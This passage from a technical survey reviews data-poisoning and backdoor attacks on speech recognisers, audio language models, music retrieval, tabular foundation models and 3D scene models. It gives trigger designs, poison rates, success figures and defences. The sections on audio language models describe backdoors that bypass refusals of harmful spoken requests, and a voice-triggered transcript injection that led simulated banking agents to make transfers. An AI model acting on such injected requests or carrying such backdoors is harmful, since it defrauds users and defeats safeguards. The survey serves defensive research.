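The simplest trigger is background noise. Xin and colleagues used rain, a whistle and birdsong, and found that cicada noise recorded along with the speaker also worked. The attacker may not have to play the sound, because real rain could activate the backdoor.

Other triggers change the speech itself. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that alters pitch or timbre, the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note. The echo of a particular room can also be a trigger.

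An attacker can also add a faint artificial signal to training recordings. *FlowMur* (2023) uses a stand-in model to compute the signal, limits its length and loudness, and adjusts it to the loudness of each recording. It inserts the signal at a random position each time, so the victim's model learns to respond to it wherever it occurs. The attacker only has to release the altered dataset, and anyone who trains on it installs the backdoor.

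### Recognisers

Xin and colleagues attacked small speech models that chose between ten words, using the sound of rain as the trigger. When they poisoned 2% of the training recordings and changed the labels, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. At 5%, or about 1,000 recordings, it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. A trigger lasting a tenth of a second was enough to pass 90%. When the labels stayed correct, one of the two models needed a poison rate of 5% to pass 90%, and the other needed more.

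A recent attack on speech emotion recognition needed far more poison. In *Backdoor Attacks on Speech Emotion Recognition via TTS-Generated Poisoning*, Huang, Xie and Zhang (2026) made the trigger with a speech synthesiser, added it near the end of each poisoned recording and relabelled the recording "angry". They fine-tuned four pretrained models on each of four speech collections. They refer to "low poisoning ratios" in the abstract, but they tested rates from 10% to 100% and used 60% in their main comparison. At 60%, the attack's average success rate was 96.3% for Arabic speech, 82.8% for English, 80.0% for French and 53.1% for Mandarin. Accuracy on ordinary recordings, averaged over poison rates up to 60%, fell from 87.0% to 84.6%.

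These success rates may be somewhat inflated, because the formula also counts recordings that were already angry. The effect could be large for the Arabic collection, which has only three emotions. One detailed example also fits badly with the average success rates. On triggered French recordings, a poisoned model chose the correct emotion only 2% of the time, averaged over seven emotions. If the trigger had reliably produced "angry", the model would have been right about the angry recordings, and that alone would have kept the average above 10%. In this example, the trigger seems to have confused the model more than it pushed it towards "angry".

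The gap between 2% and 60% may be partly due to dataset size. Emotional speech datasets tend to be small, so a low poison rate may leave only a few dozen poisoned recordings. These results all come from recognisers, which match a sound to one of a few labels. A generator has to produce the sound itself, so neither the poison rates nor the success rates apply to it.

### Language models that listen

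In many audio language models, an encoder processes the sound and a connector converts the encoder's output into input for an ordinary language model. Developers often reuse parts that others have trained. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) tested which of these parts can carry a backdoor.

Fortier and colleagues used a typewriter click as their trigger. It lasted about a fifth of a second and was as loud as the speech. They poisoned 5% of the examples for transcription and 7.5% for recognising emotion, gender or age. Across four encoders, the attacks succeeded between 51.8% and 99.4% of the time. For transcription, the click had to repeat throughout the recording, because a single click affected only the words near it.

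The researchers then poisoned one part at a time. For the first two columns of results below, they trained only the named part on poisoned data. For the last two, they took that part from a fully poisoned system and trained the other parts around it on clean data.

| Part | Transcription, only this part poisoned | Emotion, only this part poisoned | Transcription, part reused | Emotion, part reused |
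|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 95.9% | 90.1% | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Connector | 59.0% | 85.3% | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Language model | 0.0% | 57.1% | 0.0% | 17.2% |

The encoder is the most dangerous part to reuse from an untrusted source, but training the other parts on clean data usually removed the backdoor. The two lowest emotion figures are about what random guessing among six emotions would give. Fortier and colleagues suggest that the emotion backdoor survived in a reused encoder because emotion is ambiguous. A false transcript conflicts with clean training data, but a frightened voice could plausibly be an angry one.

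A common way to find poisoned examples also failed here. It sorts the model's internal representations of the training data into two groups, in the hope that one will contain the poisoned examples, but the recordings were grouped by the speaker's gender instead. Sorting into four groups did isolate the poisoned examples. However, the researchers found that number by trial and error, and a defender wouldn't know which group to remove.

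#### Harmful answers to fast or emotional speech

Lin and colleagues trained three audio language models to refuse harmful spoken requests unless the recording contained a trigger. They put triggers into 5% of the training part of a new 2,000-item collection, which is at most 100 recordings. The table gives average success rates for five triggers, with no defence and against two defences: voice detection, which removes everything that isn't speech, and Fine-Mixing, which blends the poisoned model's parameters with those of a clean one.

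| Trigger | No defence | Voice detection | Fine-Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking speed | 100.0% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Emotion | 100.0% | 76.3% | 1.6% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | 30.9% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% | 0.0% |

Volume probably fails as a trigger because the models have learned to ignore it, or because it barely survives the conversion. On a logarithmic scale, turning up a recording adds the same amount to every measurement, which is easy to remove. Voice detection deals with noise but can't remove a trigger that is part of the speech. Fine-Mixing seriously damaged one of the three models, which the averages don't show. That model became nearly useless and refused at most 22% of harmful requests that had no trigger.

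Speaking speed and emotion are awkward triggers for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because users often talk fast or get upset and might set off the backdoor by accident.

#### A person's voice as the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a speaker's identity. The compromised model transcribes everyone normally except one chosen person, whose voice activates the backdoor. The attacker must control the fine-tuning but needs no access to the victim's recordings after training.

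The training has two phases. Recognisers normally learn to produce the same text whoever is speaking, so the attacker first makes the model pay more attention to voices, by minimising:

total loss = transcription loss + 0.3 · speaker-identification loss

In the second phase, the attacker fine-tunes the model on recordings of the target with false transcripts, mixed with correctly transcribed speech from other people. Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of real speech and 18 minutes of cloned speech. They tested the fine-tuned model only on real recordings from other sessions.

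When the target was the actor Judi Dench and the false transcript was "I am hacked", the attack worked on 90.2% of her recordings for Whisper-medium, a widely used speech recogniser, and 97.0% for another called Parakeet. Other speakers triggered it at most 1.7% of the time in the main test. When four other actors were the targets, the success rate on Whisper-medium was only 49.9% to 67.7%. Whisper-medium's word error rate on one collection of ordinary speech also rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a careful customer would notice. Two audio language models were even less selective. One produced "I am hacked" for about a fifth of the recordings in that collection, and the other for about a quarter.

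For the fixed phrase, training on the false transcripts alone worked about as well as using both phases, though with more false alarms. This suggests an attacker who can only supply data might manage a cruder version of the attack. However, the training mix repeated the target's recordings 12 times, which ordinary contributors can't count on. The first phase mattered much more when the attacker wanted to reverse the meaning of each sentence by adding or removing "not". This worked 35.0% of the time with both phases and 12.6% without the first.

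The most worrying test connected the recogniser to an AI agent that could make bank transfers in a simulated environment. The backdoored Whisper-medium added a request for a $5,000 transfer to 93.2% of the target's transcripts (the abstract gives 96.9%). When the request was present, four language models carried out the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases. The agent received the altered transcript as its user's own message, so nothing obvious marked the request as suspect. Fine-tuning on clean data removed the backdoor. Disguising the speaker's voice weakened it, but an attacker who prepares for this defence can get round it.

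### Speech and music generators

*Mental Damage* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on music systems that improve a vague request, such as "calm music for studying", by looking up detailed descriptions of similar music and adding them to the prompt. The attacker puts false descriptions into the database the system searches, a form of retrieval poisoning.

Each false description begins with text that resembles the user's likely request, so that the system retrieves it. The rest specifies sounds that don't clash with the request but suit a very different purpose, such as a horror film. Slow tempo, long low notes and heavy echo would suit both a horror film and music to fall asleep to. In one example, a user asks for sleep music and the system retrieves descriptions of dark, ritualistic drones.

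Wen and colleagues tested 50 requests on a small version of MusicGen, an open music generator from Meta, with a database of 5,521 descriptions. They added five false descriptions for each request. When the system looked up five descriptions, on average 91% were the attacker's. They measured the effect with CLAP, a model that scores how well a sound matches a text. The music's similarity to the attacker's theme rose from 0.25 to 0.45, while its similarity to the user's request fell only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.27.

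The study shows that false descriptions can shift the output, but it had no listening test, so it doesn't show whether anyone would hear the difference. It also used CLAP to choose which descriptions to retrieve, so the same model helped select the attack and evaluate it. And because the attacker picks themes that share many sounds with the request, some listeners might still find the music suitable for sleeping.

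There is even less evidence about poisoned training data. Kapoor and colleagues' survey classifies attacks by the kind of data the attacker alters and the kind of output affected, and it cites no poisoning study with audio output. At least one attack on speech synthesis had appeared by then, since Huang and colleagues cite BadTTS, a 2024 conference paper on weaknesses in text-to-speech models. Such an attack seems feasible in principle, since a volunteer who contributes to a speech collection could pair a rare phrase with the wrong words or tone. No published test comparable to the fixed-count experiments on language models shows how many such recordings an attack would take.

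The gap has several likely causes. Researchers can retrain only open models, and few strong speech and music generators are open. Collections of music with good descriptions are small, so it is hard to study the effect of a few poisoned examples in a very large dataset. Measuring an attack's success is also expensive. A program can check whether a recogniser wrote "angry", but listeners have to judge whether a song sounds menacing or a synthetic voice sounds like a particular person, and they must be paid and often disagree.

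### Protecting voices and music

People can also add protective perturbations to their own recordings, as artists do with pictures. The tools have different objectives, depending on what they are meant to prevent.

AntiFake, which Yu, Zhai and Zhang presented in 2023, targets programs that clone a voice from a short sample. These programs use an encoder to turn the sample into numbers that describe the speaker. AntiFake searches for a small change to the recording that moves those numbers away from the real speaker's, so the clone sounds like somebody else. *SafeSpeech* (2025) also protects voices against synthesis, but uses a stand-in model to find changes that should spoil what many different synthesisers learn from the recording. Its developers have published their code, data and trained models, which lets others check the protection but helps anyone who wants to defeat it.

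Whereas Nightshade teaches an image generator something false, HarmonyCloak, which Meerza, Sun and Liu presented in 2025, tries to keep a music generator from learning much from a song. It looks for a change to the song that makes the generator's training error as small as possible. Training works by correcting errors, so the model learns very little from a song that seems to produce none.

All these tools have to keep their changes hard to hear. Software can measure whether a cloned voice still matches the real speaker, but listeners have to judge whether the protected recording still sounds acceptable and whether the generator's output is worse.

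As with pictures, the protection can fail if someone cleans the recording before copying it. *De-AntiFake*, by Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), tested this for voice cloning and found that existing cleaning methods removed much of the perturbation but left distortions that still made the clones worse. A second step weakened the protection further by using the sequence of speech sounds in the recording to bring it closer to natural speech. Recordings that are already public have no protection to remove, and Krčo and colleagues needed only two minutes of such recordings.

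## How can a few false rows mislead a model of tables?

The attack on music systems altered a database that the systems searched, so it didn't require training a model on the false entries. Some models of tables have a similar weakness, and a single false row is often enough to exploit it. A table here is a set of records in rows and columns. A bank's table of past loans, for example, might have one row per loan and columns for details such as the borrower's income and debts.

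Table generators learn from a real table and produce an artificial one with similar statistics, which an organisation can share when the real records are confidential. *SoK* (2026), a study of privacy attacks on such tables, describes the main designs. CTGAN is a generative adversarial network adapted to tables. TVAE learns to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild the record from them. It makes new records by applying the rebuilding step to random numbers. TabDDPM is a diffusion model for tables.

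Tabular foundation models predict labels instead of generating tables. Developers train them in advance, mostly on large numbers of artificial tables. A user then supplies labelled rows, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and one unlabelled row, called the query row. The model predicts the missing label in a single pass, without training on the user's table. The labelled rows serve the same purpose as worked examples in a language model's prompt. Manipulating those rows is called in-context poisoning.

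### One false row

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested the simplest form of this attack. The attacker wants the model to give one query row, the target row, the wrong label. The attacker copies that row exactly, attaches the wrong label, and replaces a randomly chosen row in the context with the copy. This requires no access to the model, but the attacker must know the target row's values beforehand and have write access to the table that supplies the context. A bank employee who records how past loans turned out and then applies for a loan would have both.

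Alparslan tested two current models, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3.5, on 30 public datasets with purely numerical columns and two possible labels. He had collected 32 datasets but dropped two on which the models did poorly. He cut each dataset to at most 3,000 rows and used four-fifths of them as context, so contexts ranged from 432 to 2,400 rows. He drew 1,480 target rows in total from the rest and counted only those that a model labelled correctly without the attack, about 1,300 for each model.

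A control test for every target row replaced the same context rows with the same copies, but gave the copies the true label. This separates the effect of the false label from the effect of adding a duplicate to the context or losing a genuine row.

Averaged over the datasets, one false row reversed 53% of TabICLv2's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN-3.5's. Two false rows reversed 79% and 90%, and three reversed 94% and 97%. In the largest contexts, three rows are 0.125% of the data. The false label explains these reversals, because the correctly labelled copies reversed only one correct prediction in the whole experiment. Adding one correctly labelled copy also corrected 79% of TabICLv2's wrong predictions and 84% of TabPFN-3.5's.

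Results varied widely between datasets around these averages. A single false row reversed every correct prediction on the eeg-eye-state dataset and none on Pulsar-Dataset. On puma8NH, three false rows reversed 12% of TabICLv2's predictions but all of TabPFN-3.5's.

The attack barely changes ordinary quality measures. Alparslan tracked the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random row of one class above a random row of the other. The AUC on the remaining test rows changed by at most 0.001 on average. A bank that monitored its model's overall performance would not notice that the prediction for one applicant had changed.

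The study never varied the size of the context within a dataset, so the results don't show whether the attack's success depends on the number of false rows or their share of the context. However, only 14 of TabICLv2's target rows and 12 of TabPFN-3.5's withstood five false copies, and most of those had a genuine duplicate with the true label in the context. The number of false rows an attacker needs therefore seems to depend on how much genuine data closely matches the target, and perhaps not much on the size of the table. Nightshade's attack on image generators follows a similar pattern.

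### How the false row changes the prediction

TabPFN-3.5 predicts by a weighted vote. It gives every context row a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the predicted probability of a label is the total weight of the rows with that label. A false row usually wins this vote with less than half the weight, even though no other row matches the target as well.

Suppose an applicant's true label is "defaulted" and the attacker wants the model to predict "repaid". In this invented example, rows marked "defaulted" have a total weight of 0.88 before the attack, and rows marked "repaid" have 0.12. The attacker then inserts one copy of the application, marked "repaid", which receives a weight of 0.30.

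| | Genuine "defaulted" rows | Genuine "repaid" rows | False "repaid" row | Total for "repaid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.88 | 0.12 | – | 0.12 |
| If the genuine rows kept their proportions | 0.616 | 0.084 | 0.30 | 0.384 |
| If the "repaid" rows also gain weight | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

In the middle row, the genuine rows split the remaining 0.70 of the weight in the same proportions as before. The total for "repaid" stays below half, so the prediction does not change. In the last row, the false copy has the same weight, but the model also gives more weight to genuine loans marked "repaid", which brings the total for "repaid" above half.

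The measured weights follow the last pattern. The table gives averages for the predictions that the attack reversed.

| False rows | Rows with the true label | Genuine rows with the wrong label | False rows' own weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 23.5% | 45.5% | 31.0% |
| Two | 10.2% | 34.7% | 55.1% |
| Three | 4.1% | 24.1% | 71.7% |

One false copy reversed the model's prediction for some target rows. Before the attack, the wrong label had only 11% of the weight for those rows. With the false copy added, genuine rows of the wrong class had about four times that weight. With three copies, the false rows could usually win the vote alone, and the wrong prediction was confident, with only about 4% left for the true label.

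The genuine rows can gain weight because the model processes the whole context together before the vote, so one row's label can change how much the other rows count. Alparslan measured this change but did not intervene inside the model to find the cause, which could be a change in how the model represents the target row, the context rows, or both.

TabICLv2 has no such vote. It turns each row into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow, and a small network at the end reads the target row's embedding and produces the label. Alparslan compared the direction of that arrow with the average direction of each class:

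*m* = cos(target, wrong class) / cos(target, true class)

The cosine is 1 when two arrows point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. If *m* is above 1, the target row lies closer to the wrong class. On average, *m* rose from 0.82 to 1.05 when one false row reversed the prediction, and from 0.75 to 0.90 when it did not. The class averages hardly moved, as expected when one row among hundreds changes, so nearly all of the shift came from the target row's own embedding. Among the 25 genuine rows nearest to a reversed target, the number with the wrong label rose from about 1 to about 21.

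The ratio only approximates what the final network does. With one false row, about a quarter of the reversed predictions still had an *m* below 1.

### Models that train on the same rows

To test whether only tabular foundation models have this weakness, Alparslan trained three older kinds of model on the same poisoned contexts. The table shows the average share of correct predictions that the attack reversed.

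| Model | One false row | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 53% | 79% | 94% | 99% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 65% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Random forest | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| CatBoost | 52% | 80% | 93% | 99% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 3% | 5% | 9% |

A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, here 100, each trained on its own random sample of the rows. Each sample has about a 63% chance of including any given row. The trees keep splitting the data until every group contains only one label, so a tree trained on the false copy will normally give the target row the copy's label. This produces about 63 wrong votes out of 100, which probably explains why the forest failed almost completely. The 16 target rows that withstood one false copy all had a genuine duplicate.

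Logistic regression fits one weight per column to the whole table, so one row among hundreds barely changes those weights. But when there was no attack, it was the least accurate of the five models, with an average AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.958 for TabICLv2 and 0.962 for TabPFN-3.5.

CatBoost builds small decision trees one after another, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. One false row reversed about as many of CatBoost's predictions as TabICLv2's, but on different datasets. On Pulsar-Dataset, it reversed 59% of CatBoost's predictions and none of either foundation model's, while on phoneme the figures were 23% and 98%. A dataset's vulnerability therefore depends partly on the model. The overall rates in the table may not hold for other datasets, because Alparslan selected the datasets on which the two foundation models did well.

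He concludes that the foundation models reason soundly from forged evidence. The prediction follows the label on the copy, more copies have a stronger effect, and genuine duplicates counteract them, which is how a good statistical method should respond to new observations. These results show that the models treat the false row as evidence, but not that they give it the right weight. How far one row should outweigh hundreds of similar ones depends on how often labels in that table are wrong, which the experiment didn't measure. A test on artificial tables with a known rate of labelling errors could compare each model's response with the ideal one.

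A false row can affect a model trained on a table only if it arrives before training, and organisations often check and archive training data. Companies now offer tabular foundation models that run inside a database and read the current table for each prediction. With these models, an attacker can wait until he knows the target row, insert a false copy of it, and delete the copy after the prediction. Unless the operator logged the rows the model read, nobody can later reconstruct why the model made that prediction.

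### Searching for duplicates

The false row in this attack is easy to find. Before each prediction, the operator can search the context for a row with exactly the same values as the query row. This check needs no model, and it found every false row in the experiment. It also raised false alarms for an average of about 2% of ordinary query rows. The rate was near zero on most datasets, but it was 19% on one about wine and 29% on one about mammography, where many genuine records are identical. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the prediction, but it doesn't prove there was an attack.

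An attacker could probably evade a search for duplicates by changing one value slightly. Alparslan used exact copies to show that the weakness exists, and says that a near copy would escape the search. He didn't test how many predictions near copies reverse, or how far a copy can differ from the target before the attack fails. Those results would show whether searching for duplicates helps against an attacker who knows about it. He also recommends restricting who can write to the table, a defense that doesn't depend on those results.

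The study also covers only two labels, numerical columns and contexts of at most 2,400 rows, so the results may differ for larger tables or for columns that contain categories such as job titles. All five models ran with default settings. The attacker knows the target row exactly, which is realistic for someone who submits it himself but less so for an outsider. Some systems put only the rows most similar to the query into the context, so a false row among them amounts to retrieval poisoning. An exact copy of the target row would be certain to be included. The context would then contain fewer genuine rows to counter it, but those rows would be more similar to the target. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

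### Corrupting the whole context

An attacker who wants worse predictions for everyone has a harder task. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) worked out how three models reach their predictions, then designed corruptions to exploit what they found. The models were TabICLv2, Mitra and TabPFNv2, an earlier version of TabPFN.

TabPFNv2 also appears to take a weighted vote over the context rows in one late layer. Forcing that layer to weight all rows equally reduced accuracy from 87% to 49%, no better than always guessing the most common label. TabICLv2 behaves almost as if it gave each row the label of the nearest class average. That rule reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 86.4% for the model. Mitra resembles TabPFNv2, though the vote explains its predictions less fully.

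The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the corruptions on 24 datasets. Without corruption, all three models scored about 88%.

| Corruption | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels on the rows closest to all the others | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Ranks in place of the original values | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |
| Altered balance between strong and weak patterns of variation | −8.3 | −5.0 | −8.9 |
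| False labels at the centre of a class | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The first two corruptions hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 more than they hurt an ordinary neural network trained on the same corrupted rows, so these models seem to have a weakness of their own. Mitra withstands the second because it already converts values to something like ranks. The third hurt the ordinary network at least as much, which suggests that it would damage almost any flexible model. The second and third both require control of the whole table, so someone who can add only a few rows could not use either.

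The last line of the table contrasts most sharply with Alparslan's result. A false label at the centre of a class has almost no effect on overall accuracy, while in Alparslan's attack a false copy of one particular row usually reverses the prediction for that row. But the two studies measure different things. Alparslan's attack would also barely change an average over all test rows, and a false row at the centre of a class might reverse predictions for a few nearby rows without changing the average.

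### Altering the query row

In both studies the attacker changes the rows that the model learns from. Much of the earlier research on attacks against tables concerns changes to the query row, known as evasion. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five evasion methods on four models and eleven datasets. The attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. The simplest method works out whether raising or lowering the value in each column would increase the model's error, then moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that would.

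An applicant who misreports his income and debts in this way changes only his own application, leaving the records of past loans and everyone else's predictions unchanged. In Alparslan's attack, the application is truthful but a past record is false. Catching both attacks requires checking both the application and the past records in the context.

He and colleagues also score how hard each change is to notice, which is harder to judge in a table than in a picture. Their measures include how far the altered row is from the original, how many columns differ, and how well the new values fit the rest of the data. These scores don't work for false rows in a model's context, because an exact copy of a genuine row would score perfectly on all three even though a search for duplicates would find it immediately.

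### Spoiling a synthetic table

A generator of synthetic tables makes no single prediction for an attacker to reverse, so research on generators has looked at the quality of the whole output. In *Quality Degradation Attack in Synthetic Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker with inside access who can alter the real table before a generator learns from it. This could be the data's owner, an employee of the company that produces the synthetic version, or an intruder. The recipient can't easily detect the damage because the real table is confidential and can't be compared with the synthetic one.

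The researchers used three datasets and three generators: CTGAN, TVAE and NFLOW. NFLOW is a normalizing flow, a type of model that can calculate the exact probability it assigns to each record. In one attack, they reversed the labels of 10%, 30% or 50% of the rows. In the other, they ranked the columns by importance and kept only the top 10%, 30% or 50%. They trained three classifiers on the synthetic tables and tested them on real data. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with classifiers trained on synthetic tables generated from unaltered data.

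| Change to the real table | Logistic regression | Random forest | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of labels reversed | −1.3 | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| 30% of labels reversed | −2.1 | −9.4 | −4.3 |
| 50% of labels reversed | −43.2 | −41.0 | −44.0 |
| Top 10% of columns kept | −2.0 | −11.8 | −8.9 |
| Top 30% of columns kept | −2.0 | −6.4 | −2.8 |
| Top 50% of columns kept | −24.6 | −21.5 | −23.0 |

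Liu and colleagues conclude that even small manipulations substantially reduce the usefulness of synthetic data, but their figures don't support this. Reversing a tenth of the labels, or 4,800 rows in a table of 48,000, is already a large intervention, and it lowered accuracy by less than 5%. The collapse at 50% is weak evidence about generators, because reversing a random half of the labels when only two are possible makes them all random, and no model could learn to predict them.

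The results for removed columns are harder to explain. The paper describes keeping only 10% of the columns as the most aggressive version, but accuracy fell most when half of them remained. The paper doesn't discuss this or report how much the results varied between runs.

The attacker in this study tries to make the synthetic table's statistics differ as much as possible from the real table's, assuming this will also lower accuracy. The link was weak. Reversing 10% of the labels raised one standard measure of the difference between the two tables by 388% but barely changed accuracy. Reversing 50% raised it by only 295%, but accuracy collapsed.

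An insider can also tamper with the generator or its output. Stopping training after 10 passes through the data instead of 100 reduced the classifiers' accuracy by less than 2%. Adding heavy noise to the finished table reduced logistic regression's accuracy by 41% but the random forest's by less than 1%. Doubling every number in the finished table reduced logistic regression's accuracy by 18%, but a recipient would surely notice implausible customer ages such as 140.

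All these results are averages over the three generators, so they don't show whether CTGAN, TVAE or NFLOW is affected most. The study also left out diffusion generators. In *SoK*'s privacy experiments, the original records tended to be easiest to reconstruct from the tables produced by TabDDPM, a diffusion generator. My guess is that a generator that reproduces its data so closely might also reproduce false rows closely.

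Liu and colleagues also did not test a manipulation with a narrower purpose. An insider who wanted to mislead the recipient rather than just annoy him might prefer something like the associative poisoning of image datasets. For example, he could make a drug appear to work better in women without changing the number of women or the number of recoveries. Tests with random label reversals don't show how many rows he would have to alter.

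## How can models of scenes, maps and places be manipulated?

One false row usually misled a model of tables unless genuine duplicates of the target row contradicted it. Models that rebuild a three-dimensional scene from photographs have a similar protection, because several photographs usually show the same spot from different angles. An attacker who wants to add an object to the scene has to counteract all the photographs that don't contain it.

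The two kinds of spatial data are photographs of a scene and geographic data, which includes maps, satellite images and movement traces (records of where a person or vehicle was over time).

### Two ways to rebuild a scene

Both main methods start from photographs of one scene and a record of where the camera was for each photograph. They produce a model that can draw the scene from viewpoints nobody photographed.

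A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a neural network that stores the scene in its parameters. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density, which expresses how much the point blocks light. To calculate a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera into the scene, queries the network at points along the ray, and adds up the results:

pixel colour = sum over the points of *T* · (1 − exp(−*τ* · *δ*)) · *c*

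Here *c* is the colour at a point, *τ* its density, *δ* the distance to the next point, and *T* the share of light that gets past all the nearer points. Training adjusts the network until the calculated pixels match the photographs.

Gaussian splatting represents the scene without a neural network, as a cloud of soft-edged blobs called Gaussians, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. To draw a picture, the software projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends their colours. The number of blobs changes during training, as the software splits or copies blobs where the picture lacks detail and deletes those that have become almost transparent. The scenes in the main tests of *Poison-splat* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used between about 170,000 and 5.8 million blobs.

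These methods are generative only in a broad sense, because the finished model can draw new views only of the scene it was fitted to. The training set is often about a hundred photographs, far fewer than image generators use.

### An object visible from one viewpoint

In *IPA-NeRF*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in radiance fields that is triggered by a specific camera position. The model shows an image chosen by the attacker from that position, but the scene should look normal from elsewhere. In a model of a real road, they changed a "no passing" sign to "no parking" when seen from one viewpoint.

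The attack runs during training and repeats three steps, 1,000 times in the main experiment:

1. The attacker copies the partly trained model and briefly trains the copy to show the false picture from the chosen viewpoint, while keeping views 13 and 15 degrees away unchanged.
2. The copy redraws the training photographs. A limit keeps each pixel within 32 brightness levels of the original, on the usual scale of 0 to 255.
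3. The real model trains on the redrawn photographs for 200 steps.

The real model never trains on the false picture itself. Faint changes in the photographs from other viewpoints push it towards showing that picture.

Jiang and colleagues measured the results with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses in decibels how closely two pictures match. A rise of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared error. On eight synthetic objects, with a picture of the Earth as the target, the attacked viewpoint matched the target at 25.1 decibels on average. Other unseen viewpoints matched the true scene at 26.9 decibels, compared with 29.8 for a model without the attack. This means the attack roughly doubled their squared error. The neighbouring views at 13 and 15 degrees matched less well, at 22.4 decibels, even though the attack was designed to protect them. With a second target picture,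 the attacked viewpoint matched the target much less closely, at 19.3 decibels.

The attack by Jiang and colleagues requires access to the training run, which someone who only uploads photographs doesn't have. They emphasise that they alter only the training photographs, but the attack alters these again in every cycle, in response to the current state of the model.

#### Why this failed on splatting

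*StealthAttack* (Ke, Xie and colleagues, 2025) adapted IPA-NeRF to Gaussian splatting and found that it had almost no effect. The paper attributes this to the way splatting stores a scene. A radiance field stores geometry implicitly in a network's parameters, which allows an object to appear from only one direction. In splatting, every blob has a definite position in the scene. If one photograph shows a dog on the lawn and the others show an empty lawn, a blob that improves the match to the first photograph worsens the match to the others, so training treats the dog as an error and removes it.

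Their solution is to put the blobs where the other cameras are unlikely to see them. Some places lie outside every other camera's field of view, and others are hidden from those cameras behind a solid object. The attacker finds candidates as follows:

1. He builds an ordinary splatting model of the scene, encloses it in a box and divides the box into small cells. The density *ρ* of a cell is the total opacity of the blobs in it.
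2. He smooths these densities, so that every point *x* in the box has a value. The method, kernel density estimation, averages over all cells *s*:

   *f*(*x*) = average of *K*(*x* − centre of *s*) · *ρ*(*s*)

*K* is a bell curve, so nearby cells count for more than distant ones. The attacker then draws a ray from the attacked camera through each pixel of the false object. He finds where *f* is lowest on the ray between a point just in front of the camera and the first real surface, and places a blob of that pixel's colour there.

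The blobs line up to form the object when seen from the attacked viewpoint. They may lie at quite different distances, so they should not form it when seen from another angle. The search measures only how empty a place is, which indirectly indicates whether other cameras can see it.

The attacker also adds random noise to every photograph except the attacked one. The noise differs between photographs, so their views of the scene are no longer closely consistent, and training is less likely to remove the false object. The noise starts strong and declines steadily to zero, which gives the model time to recover the real scene.

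The table shows average PSNR on seven photographed scenes. For the attacked viewpoint, PSNR is measured only on the false object. Ke and colleagues counted an attack as successful if that PSNR exceeded 25 decibels and the other viewpoints lost no more than 3 decibels.

| Attack on splatting | False object at attacked viewpoint | Real scene at other viewpoints | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 29.5 | – |
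| IPA-NeRF, adapted | 13.2 | 27.4 | – |
| Edited photograph only | 13.2 | 29.5 | 0 of 7 |
| Edited photograph and noise | 13.3 | 27.8 | 0 of 7 |
| Edited photograph and placed blobs | 26.0 | 29.4 | 6 of 7 |
| All three | 27.0 | 27.8 | 7 of 7 |

The placed blobs account for nearly all of the attack's effect, although Ke and colleagues call the combination of blobs and noise crucial. Adding noise produced one more success and improved the result at the attacked viewpoint by one decibel. But it reduced image quality at the other viewpoints by 1.6 decibels, which means nearly half again as much squared error. For six of the seven scenes, an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would do better without the noise.

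The original IPA-NeRF also did badly in this comparison when attacking two kinds of radiance field, scoring only 16.0 and 17.6 at the attacked viewpoint. Ke and colleagues had halved its training time for those models, which may have lowered its scores. The splatting version was trained for the full 30,000 steps, so short training doesn't explain its failure.

#### How much the other photographs matter

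The attack was much weaker at viewpoints that other cameras covered well. On a third dataset, with irregular camera paths, Ke and colleagues ranked viewpoints by how densely other views covered them. The false object scored 29.9 at the least covered viewpoints, 26.7 at the middle ones and 17.5 at the most covered. The lowest score is well below their own threshold for success and slightly below the 18.0 that IPA-NeRF reached at the same viewpoints on one type of radiance field, though they describe the attack as still effective there. Across 36 test cases from three datasets, the full attack succeeded in 64% to 83%, depending on how strict the thresholds were.

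The false object mainly disturbed views within about five degrees of the attacked one. The method could also plant objects at two, three or four viewpoints of a scene at once, with scores of about 27 at each. The poisoned scenes had 88% fewer blobs, because the noise prevented training from adding fine detail. The paper presents this as a gain in efficiency, but it might also reveal the attack to an operator who knew how many blobs such a scene normally has.

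To place blobs, an attacker must control the point cloud from which training starts, and to use the declining noise, they must control training itself. Someone who can only supply photographs is limited to the edited photograph, which never worked.

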